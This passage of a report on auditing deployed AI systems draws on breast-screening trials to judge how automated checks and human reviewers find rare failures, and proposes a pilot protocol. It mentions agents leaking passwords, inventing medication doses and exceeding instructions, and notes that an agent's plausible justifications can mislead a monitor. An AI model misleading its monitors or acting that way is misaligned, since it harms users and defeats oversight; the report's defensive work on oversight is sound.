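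A new test's role determines what researchers have to measure. A triage test does harm when it screens out patients whose disease the existing test would have caught, so researchers can concentrate on those patients. Researchers studying an add-on meant to find more disease need to verify only the cases that the existing test clears and the new one flags. Bossuyt and colleagues argue that in each role, the test's own sensitivity and specificity matter less than how it changes the accuracy of the whole process.

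A check can be used for triage, by selecting what reviewers read, or as a replacement, as at Pinterest, where a language model's verdicts stand in for the reviewers'. An audit could also use the check in the constructed example as an add-on, by running it on the 20,000 interactions that reviewers have already read. The check would send about 100 of these back for a second look each month. But reviewers miss an average of only 0.2 failures a month in this sample, and the check would flag about one of those a year (0.08 a month).

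In any of these roles, the reviewers may or may not see the check's result. The three breast-screening studies below differ on this point.

### Ultrasound read separately from the mammogram

The American-led trial ACRIN 6666 recruited 2,809 women with dense breast tissue and an elevated risk of cancer. Each woman had a mammogram and an ultrasound in random order, and the radiologist reading one test did not see the result of the other. *Combined screening with ultrasound and mammography vs mammography alone* (2008) reports that in the first round, 40 of the 2,637 women with complete follow-up had cancer.

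| | Suspicious on ultrasound | Not suspicious on ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious on mammogram | 8 | 12 |
| Not suspicious on mammogram | 12 | 8 |

Each test caught half of the cancers. If their errors were independent, both tests would have missed about 10 of the same cancers, and the actual overlap was no greater than that. Reliability engineers hope for this kind of independence in an added check. Adding ultrasound raised cancers found from 7.6 to 11.8 per 1,000 women, but the precision of biopsy recommendations fell from 22.6% to 11.2%. Doctors recommended 192 more biopsies and confirmed 12 more cancers from them, or 16 extra biopsies for each extra cancer.

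The trial continued for two more annual rounds, in which ultrasound still found an additional 3.7 cancers per 1,000 women. In those rounds, mammography and ultrasound together appeared to catch 76% of cancers. But 612 of the women also had an MRI scan after the third round, and 16 of them had cancer. The two older tests had caught only seven of the 16, or 44%. Sixteen cancers are too few for a precise figure, but the estimate probably fell because MRI found cancers that nobody had been counting as misses.

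Because the radiologists read each test without knowing the result of the other, the trial measured how much information ultrasound contains. It couldn't show how radiologists' reading of a mammogram changes when they can see a second opinion. It also had no comparison group without ultrasound, so it couldn't show whether finding more cancers early left fewer to be discovered later.

### Software that marks mammograms

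Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas of a mammogram on the screen for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets. Researchers then studied its use in ordinary practice, using 429,345 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time.

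| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The loss of specificity and the 20% rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the gains in sensitivity and in cancers found could have been due to chance.

Radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer, which makes the software about eight times less precise than the example's check. They seem to have taken many of the false marks seriously, since specificity would have stayed about the same if they had learned to ignore them. Their ability to tell cancers from harmless findings was also lower with the software, at 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Becoming quicker to suspect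 cancer would not by itself explain this difference, because it leads readers to find more cancers and raise more false alarms without making them worse at telling the two apart.

The software may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. Invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms, while ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is generally less dangerous, rose from 1.17 to 1.57. Either change could be due to chance, but the software tends to mark the small calcium deposits that often accompany the early form. An automated check could similarly draw an audit's reviewers towards the kind of failure it marks best.

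The study doesn't prove that the software made radiologists worse. Facilities chose whether to adopt it, and the researchers didn't know whether a radiologist had used it on a particular mammogram. Only 156 of the women screened after adoption had cancer, and the researchers estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, was more favourable and concludes that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two without it. But the software replaced a second reader in that trial, while in the American facilities it mostly added marks to an otherwise unchanged process.

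### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

MASAI, a Swedish trial of newer software, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. The AI system therefore did triage, replaced the second reader for most women, and served as an add-on to the radiologists' own reading.

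*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' judgement, brings together the trial's three main analyses. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both arms.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms. *Interval cancers* are those that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

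The trial was designed to show that AI support raised the interval-cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its aim but didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than the American comparison because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. But it tested the AI system's triage, scores and marks together. No group of radiologists worked with the triage alone, so the trial can't show whether individual radiologists read better. They might have read as before, while the triage directed the second reader to the mammograms that needed one. Sánchez also notes that none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

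### Failures that surface after the audit has passed them

The number of cancers that screening finds is a poor measure of how many it misses. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those that surface after a screening finds nothing, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the additional cancers might have surfaced more than two years later, appeared at the next screening, or never caused symptoms. Sensitivity is hard to interpret for the same reason. The trial's sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding more cancers would have raised sensitivity from 74% to 78%, about two-thirds of the actual gain.

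*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of a commercial AI system. The newer release gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The system had improved at recognising the cancers that radiologists already catch, but apparently not the others, so the first result could easily mislead a developer.

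Not every interval cancer means that a reader made a mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into those that showed no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers should have seen the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that dense tissue hides some tumours and that others give only faint signs.

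J-START, a Japanese trial of added ultrasound, had the comparison group that ACRIN 6666 lacked. According to *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer*, it divided about 73,000 women in their forties equally between mammography alone and mammography with ultrasound. Early results show 18 interval cancers with ultrasound and 35 without, which suggests the added test caught cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screenings. Specificity was lower with ultrasound, at 87.7% compared with 91.4%. However, J-START is one trial in one age group, and *Supplemental Breast Ultrasound in Mammography Screening for Women with Critically Dense Breasts* notes that reviews still stress the lack of evidence on interval cancers and deaths.

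For a deployed AI system, the nearest equivalent is a failure that is discovered some other way after the check or the reviewers have passed it. For example, a user might complain that files have disappeared, or a security team might trace a stolen password back to a chat. The developer can then look up the original interaction and see whether the check flagged it. If users reported a tenth of the 500 monthly failures in the example, the auditors would have 50 known failures a month that were found without the check's help. Two months of reports would be enough to estimate the check's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, which would otherwise take nearly ten years.

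That estimate would cover only failures that users notice and report, whereas an untreated tumour usually grows until somebody finds it. The developer would also have to keep transcripts until complaints arrive, which privacy rules may not allow.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from radiology and airport baggage screening, including *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005).

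Some of this caution is reasonable. If one interaction in 20,000 contains a failure, a suspicious detail has to be about 20,000 times as common in failures as in sound interactions before "failure" becomes the better guess. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should pass almost everything. But an audit needs reviewers who catch failures, even if they sometimes raise false alarms.

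Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51% of them on average. A majority vote among seven students missed even more. If three people are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

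which is less than p whenever p is below one half. A second and third reviewer with the same bias would therefore not help an audit whose reviewers already miss most failures.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work, with no feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. For the other third, participants learned the right answer after each response. The researchers set the share of these feedback images that showed cancerous cells at 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

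When 20% of the cells shown outside the ordinary work were cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary work. When that share was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the ordinary work was the same. The share of cancerous cells across everything they saw had risen only from 20% to 30%.

Half of the participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed the researchers to correct the answers afterwards. They used the feedback images to fit two numbers, α and β, in

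corrected log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

A positive β raises every estimate, which offsets a general reluctance to suspect cancer. In the 20% condition, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%. But when the researchers averaged nine people's corrected answers and then corrected the averages too, misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for averages of nine plain yes-or-no answers. False alarms were at about 3%.

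The experiment used one kind of image and volunteers who chose to compete, and Epping and colleagues caution that the effect may differ in other work, such as content moderation. Cancerous cells were also 4,000 times as common in the experiment as failures are in the constructed example. The experiment still shows that an organisation can change how many targets people miss by choosing which cases to give them feedback on.

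A check also changes how often reviewers meet a failure. In the example, they meet one in 20,000 random readings, one in 251 flags, and one in about seven of the cases that survive the stricter second stage. If transcripts work like images, reviewers will recognise a larger share of the failures they read among the flags than in the random sample. The auditors could extend some of this benefit to the random sample by shuffling the 1,160 surviving cases into 18,840 random ones. Reviewers would then meet a failure about once in 124 readings, and wouldn't know which interactions the check had flagged.

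### Relying on the absence of a flag

Reviewers who can see the check's result may be less careful when it raises no flag. In studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer or made a wrong suggestion. Wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained to use AI. These studies were small or lacked a suitable comparison group, so Sánchez treats the results as warnings rather than established effects.

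In the constructed example, over-reliance of this kind would make the check look better than it is. Suppose reviewers still recognise 80% of the flagged failures they read but only 40% of the unflagged ones. An audit that reads random selections from both groups and scales up the results would estimate 160 flagged failures and 120 unflagged ones. If reviewers recognised 80% of the failures in both groups, the estimates would be 160 and 240. Over-reliance would therefore lower the estimated total from 400 to 280 and raise the check's apparent sensitivity from 40% to 57%. The statisticians' method gives the right answer with a poor check only if the reviewers' verdicts don't depend on the flags.

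Over-reliance on the check could also hide failures it was never meant to find. A tired reviewer could easily assume that an unflagged conversation has nothing wrong with it, even though a check for leaked passwords doesn't look for invented medication doses. The earlier plan of 2,000 flags and 18,000 random readings gave reviewers a 94% chance of discovering invented doses in the first month. If they skimmed unflagged conversations and recognised only 40% of the failures there, the chance would be 76%.

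The simplest remedy is to hide the check's result from reviewers. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's score, and a high score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. In an audit, however, a flag may show reviewers where to look, and without it they could miss the one step in a 300-step agent session that the check had identified. Reviewers could instead record a first verdict before seeing the flag, so that it helps them without shaping their first reading. Sánchez recommends this order for doctors, but nobody has directly tested it.

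Hiding flags doesn't prevent a gradual loss of skill. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before they began using it. Audit reviewers who spend most of their time confirming flags might likewise get worse at finding failures without help, but the random sample would keep them in practice.

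### Fatigue from false alarms

The sceptics expect thousands of false flags to wear reviewers down. The evidence they can cite from AI is the trial described earlier, in which people approving a coding agent's commands blocked fewer of the dangerous ones late in a session. Fatigue may explain that decline, but so may the prevalence effect, in which people who see a long run of harmless commands come to expect more of them. Rest should help with fatigue, while people who have stopped expecting dangerous commands probably need to see more of them, for instance in planted cases with feedback.

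Reviewers may also accept false flags, as radiologists apparently did with the marking software. If reviewers wrongly accepted one false flag in 100, reading all 50,200 flags would produce about 500 false reports of failure and 160 correct ones. Such errors lead to unnecessary biopsies in breast screening, but in an audit a second reviewer could reread all 660 reported failures in about 33 hours. Wrong dismissals are more serious, because nobody normally rereads an interaction that a reviewer has passed.

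### From radiologists to reviewers of transcripts

Radiologists and audit reviewers have similar working conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists' work as the repetitive reading of hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. The biggest difference is that radiologists read every mammogram, so software can add only what they would have missed, and a small loss of concentration can cancel the benefit. In the example, people read 0.2% of the traffic. Even if the check halved the reviewers' sensitivity, 20,000 flags would still give them 32 confirmed finds a month, compared with 0.8 from random reading. The American results on marking software are therefore a weak argument against using a check to find more failures, but a good reason to protect the random sample from the check's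 influence.

Auditing an agent is also a different task from looking for a tumour, which is mostly a matter of perception. To decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions, a reviewer has to work out what the user wanted and what the agent knew. Sánchez found clear benefits from AI support in perceptual tasks, but found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap suggests that people can be given good advice and make little use of it. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments.

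It is also harder to tell whether reviewers of transcripts have improved. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer. The two people who read the same conversations with Lumivate's food-ordering agent disagreed on half of those in which either saw a defect, and there was no comparable test to show who was right.

Unlike a mammogram, an AI agent's transcript may contain a plausible justification for whatever the agent did, and METR's finding about Mythos 5 suggests that such justifications can mislead an automated monitor. The mammography trials can't show how often these justifications would persuade a human reviewer, or whether a flag would make the reviewer harder to persuade.

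## How to test a proposed check before adopting it

An audit team can't learn from radiology evidence how a particular check will perform on the team's own traffic, or how its reviewers will respond to the flags. It can learn part of this from a pilot before adopting the check. In the constructed example, about 50 extra hours of reading will usually show whether the check's flags carry any information. Finding out what the check misses takes too long for most teams to do in a pilot.

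### Naming the failure and the decision

The team first describes the failure in enough detail for two reviewers to agree about most cases. "Mishandles credentials" is too vague, but reviewers can judge whether the assistant showed a password to someone who wasn't allowed to see it.

Next, the team writes down what the developer will do with the answer. A developer who would repair each leak needs confirmed finds, while one who would withdraw the feature if it failed more than 1,000 times a month needs a better estimate of the failure rate. The team should also set the lowest yield that would justify reading the flags before it sees the results, because afterward it may be tempted to choose a minimum that the check has already met. At three minutes per flag, for example, a yield of one confirmed find per 1,000 flags means 50 hours of reading per find.

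### Running the check silently

The check then runs on live traffic for a month, with its flags stored where neither the reviewers nor the product team can see them. Hospitals do the same with medical AI. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended setting, on new cases, without affecting patients' care or the institution's work. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one such test in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists couldn't see the AI system's output, so it couldn't bias them, and the hospital used the results to choose the system's settings.

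Audit teams have no standard protocol to copy. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the scoping review found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and measure their results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also notes the lack of formal guidance.

During the silent month, the team should track the number of flags even before anyone reads them. The example's check produces about 1,670 flags a day, and that number would vary by about 40 by chance alone. If the check produces 3,000 flags one day, or none, the team should find out why. The team should also compare the number of interactions the check processed with the number the system handled, since about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed.

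*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that monitoring can alter the behaviour it measures. Until the pilot ends, the team should therefore keep the check's flags out of the model's training data and out of any rule that blocks the model's actions.

### Reading without knowing the flags

At the end of the month, the team draws 1,000 of the 50,200 flagged interactions at random and shuffles them into the usual random sample of 20,000. Reviewers read all 21,000 in the same format, without knowing which ones the check flagged. Almost all of the random sample is unflagged, so it serves as the comparison group, and the pilot adds only 50 hours to the month's work.

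Each reviewer reads the transcript and records a verdict before seeing the flag, the check's reason for it and any outside evidence, such as a network log. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this order for human review of machine decisions and suggests tracking how often the reviewer and the machine disagree. The order also shows which failures the existing audit could have found. If a reviewer recognises a failure from the transcript alone, the existing audit would have caught it if it had covered that interaction. If the reviewer recognises it only after seeing the other material, the existing audit would have missed it even if it had covered the interaction.

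The team can test the reviewers by adding 20 planted failures. Reviewers with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch about 16. A result of 16 out of 20 is consistent with any sensitivity from about 56% to 94%, which is precise enough to reveal reviewers who miss most failures. Planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

### What the readings settle

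The table shows the average number of confirmed finds for the first 1,000 flags and for a larger pilot of 20,000 readings, split equally between flagged and unflagged interactions.

| Readings | Finds with the example's check | Finds if the check flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 flagged | 32 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 unflagged | 0.24 | 0.4 |

The first 1,000 flags are enough to distinguish a useful check from a useless one. The example's check would produce at least two confirmed finds 83% of the time, while a useless check would do so less than once in 1,000 tries. The second figure depends on how often random reading finds a problem, which the team can estimate from its own records. A year of ordinary auditing covers 240,000 random readings and yields about ten finds, or 0.04 per 1,000. The estimate is much less certain if the team has only one month of records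 and no finds. By the rule of three, random reading might then yield up to 0.15 finds per 1,000, and a useless check would produce two or more about 1% of the time.

Even 1,000 readings is a lot for some audits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. At that rate, the example's auditors would read fewer than 1,000 interactions a month in total.

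The larger pilot would measure the check's precision fairly well but would reveal little about its misses. There is a 79% chance that reviewers would find no failures among the 10,000 unflagged interactions they read. Even then, by the rule of three, there could be up to about 3,700 failures a month among all the unflagged interactions, compared with an estimated 200 among the flagged ones, so the check's sensitivity could be anything from about 5% to 100%. Dividing the sample equally between flagged and unflagged interactions is also a poor way to look for misses, because reviewers read only half as many unflagged interactions as they would in the usual random sample.

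### From results to actions

| Result of the pilot | Action it supports |
|---|---|
| Flags yield many more finds than random reading, and the developer would act on each find | Adopt the check to find failures |
| Flags yield many more finds than random reading, but the decision depends on the failure rate | Adopt the check to direct sampling |
| Most finds belong to one class, and this holds in a second set of flags | Use the check for that class only |
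| Reviewers recognise many failures only at the second look, or miss many planted ones | Change the reviewing first, then repeat the pilot |
| The yield is below the minimum set in advance, or no result would change what the developer does | Reject the check |

The team can combine the first two actions. The earlier compromise of 2,000 flagged and 18,000 random readings serves both purposes, as long as the team weights its estimate to account for the different chances of selection.

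Rejecting a check takes more reading than accepting one. A team that finds nothing in 1,000 flags can rule out a yield above three finds per 1,000, but a check with a third of that yield would still be 25 times as productive as random reading. The team would have to read 75,000 flags without a find to show that the check was no better than random reading. The minimum yield set at the start makes this unnecessary. If the team wants at least one find per 1,000 flags, it can reject the check after reading 3,000 flags without a find, which takes 150 hours.

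Restricting a check to one class of traffic is worth considering when its flags lead to finds much more often there than elsewhere. Suppose that in the larger pilot, 26 of the 32 finds came from 2,000 flags on coding sessions and six came from the other 8,000 flags. If the team used the check only on coding sessions, reading every flag would take about 500 hours a month instead of 2,500, and the team would keep about four-fifths of the finds.

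But a team that compares enough classes will find one that looks good by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by looking for error patterns in one part of the data and checking them in another. They tested the procedure on shuffled data that contained no real patterns. With 41 candidate patterns, it selected at least one in 23% of trials, and checking the selected patterns in the second part of the data reduced that to 8.5%. The audit team could choose the class in the same way, using 5,000 of the flags, and then test it on the other 5,000.

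Repantis and colleagues also found that tests on small samples usually miss moderate differences. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, their procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. They also require a difference of at least ten points, which would be the wrong rule for rare failures. For example, the flags on coding sessions lead to finds 17 times as often as the other flags, but the difference is only 1.2 points.

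The team should consider the fourth row of the table before the fifth, because blind reading will make a good check look useless if reviewers can't recognise the failures it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about poor performance in general. The remedy may be a narrower use, a new fixed rule, a revised rubric or more human review, and a recommendation to "use a stronger judge" doesn't identify the cause.

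### Protecting the random sample after adoption

After adoption, the team has to keep flagged interactions from gradually taking reviewers' time away from the random sample. It can commit in writing to reading 18,000 randomly sampled interactions a month, and draw them from all traffic before anyone looks at the flags. Someone who isn't responsible for the check's results should draw the sample. Reviewers can move spare hours from flagged interactions to the random sample, but not the other way. They should also judge every sampled interaction for any kind of failure, not just the kind the check targets.

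The team should draw the 2,000 flags at random too. A flagged interaction then has about a 4% chance of being read, and an unflagged one has a 0.18% chance. Because the team knows both chances, it can estimate the failure rate by counting each failure found among the flagged interactions as about 24 failures and each one found among the unflagged interactions as about 560.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, analyse a scheme that keeps a random sample permanently. An AI system makes decisions and attaches a confidence score to each. People review every decision whose score is below a threshold and spot-check the rest with a fixed probability γ. After each error that a person finds, the threshold moves in steps of size η to keep the share of errors that escape review near a target. The difference between the actual and target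 shares is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

The guarantee holds without assumptions about the traffic or the quality of the scores, but it is very weak when errors are rare. With spot checks at 0.2%, 1/γ is 500. The example has 500 failures a month, so after one month the bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. After a year the margin would still be more than eight percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin after a month would be at least 1 in 20,000, which is the example's entire failure rate. The proofs also assume that the human auditor is always right.

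### When to retest

A pilot's result applies to one version of the system, one mix of traffic and one version of the check. If a major model release comes every 110 days, repeating the 1,000-flag pilot after each one would take about 170 hours a year. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists other changes to watch for in AI agents: drift in the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, changes in tool versions, and shifts in its environment or workload.

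Tracking the daily count of flags is an easy way to detect some of these changes. The rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.50% to 0.51% considered earlier would show up clearly, because 1,000 extra flags a month is more than four times the usual chance variation. Real traffic also varies for ordinary reasons, such as weekends, so the team should compare similar periods. Even a doubling of failures would barely change the count, so a steady count doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

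When someone edits a check's instructions, moves its threshold or replaces its language model, the team can run the old and new versions on the same stored traffic and read only the interactions on which they disagree. If the new version drops 5,000 of the old flags and adds 5,000 others, those 10,000 interactions contain all the evidence about which version is better.

Between retests, planted flaws can show whether the whole process still works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and timing each step from the agent's action through the flag and the review to the repair. One round of planted flaws would reveal a check that had stopped running.

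### Looking at the results more than once

A team that retests often, or checks a pilot's results every evening, can easily mistake chance for a real effect. An ordinary 95% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks once, at a time fixed in advance. If it tests a fresh month of data 12 times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Stopping when the results look good is even worse, because a team that reads flags until it gets a confirmed find will always get one eventually. Even a useless check will produce one after 25,000 flags on average.

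*Anytime-valid* methods limit the total risk of error no matter how often the team looks at the results or when it stops testing. Many work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the check is better than useless, at odds that would be fair if it were useless. If the check is useless, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop testing as soon as the money reaches $20 and conclude that the check is better than useless.

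For the pilot, let p₀ be the yield of a useless check, 0.04 finds per 1,000 flags, and p₁ the hoped-for yield, 3.2 per 1,000. After m flags with k confirmed finds, the gambler has

(p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(m − k)

Each find multiplies the money by about 80, and each flag without a find reduces it by about 0.3%. The money reaches $20 with one find in the first 440 flags or two in the first 1,830. The example's check would pass within 1,830 flags 98% of the time. If the team has only one clean month to estimate p₀ from, it should use the upper limit of 0.15 per 1,000. The check would then need two finds within about 1,000 flags, or one within roughly the first 20.

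*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies betting to audits in which people choose the next cases to examine based on earlier results. It reports rigorous conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some cases. For so few to be enough, failures would have to be much more common than in the example, where 20 random interactions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a failure.

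Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, decide when a developer has tested enough by using betting to set an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. They tried the method on real coding sessions, treating language models' verdicts as the truth, and stopped when the limit fell below 10%. With a true label for every session, this took 3,045 sessions on average. When an imperfect automated judge did most of the labelling, it took 896 true labels but 8,943 sessions. If people supplied the true labels, needing fewer labels but more sessions would suit an audit of a deployed system, which has plenty of sessions and few reviewers. The method requires every real failure to have some chance of getting a true label, however the judge labels it. A protected random sample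 provides that chance for any failure that reviewers can recognise.

### Adaptive human auditing

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that combines anytime-valid estimates with adaptive selection of the items people label. Several language models judge every item. The method then decides at random whether a person should label it too, with a higher probability for items on which human verdicts have been hard to predict. No item's probability can fall below a fixed floor. The method weights each human label in inverse proportion to the item's probability of selection, and uses the models' judgements to reduce the remaining noise.

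In simulations, people labelled between 5% and 20% of the items. The method usually needed about 10% to 25% fewer human labels than the best competing method for the same precision. On Chatbot Arena, where the task was to estimate how often a model's preferences matched people's, it needed about 870 labels instead of 1,100 for an interval ten percentage points wide.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the judges being accurate or independent, because randomly selecting items for human labelling corrects for their errors. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 in a simulation, the intervals still contained the true value at least as often as the stated rate, and the method still needed the fewest labels. However, having people label the items on which the judges disagreed most worked markedly worse than choosing items at random.

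None of these tests involved rare failures. Gao and colleagues estimated quantities between 50% and 62%, and their narrowest intervals were several percentage points wide, hundreds of times the example's failure rate. Labelling 5% of the example's traffic would mean 500,000 readings a month, 25 times what its reviewers can do. The team can still select items at random with known probabilities and a minimum probability for each item, but it shouldn't expect the same savings. The method also assumes that human labels are error-free and that traffic doesn't change, so the team would have to start a new estimate after each major model release.
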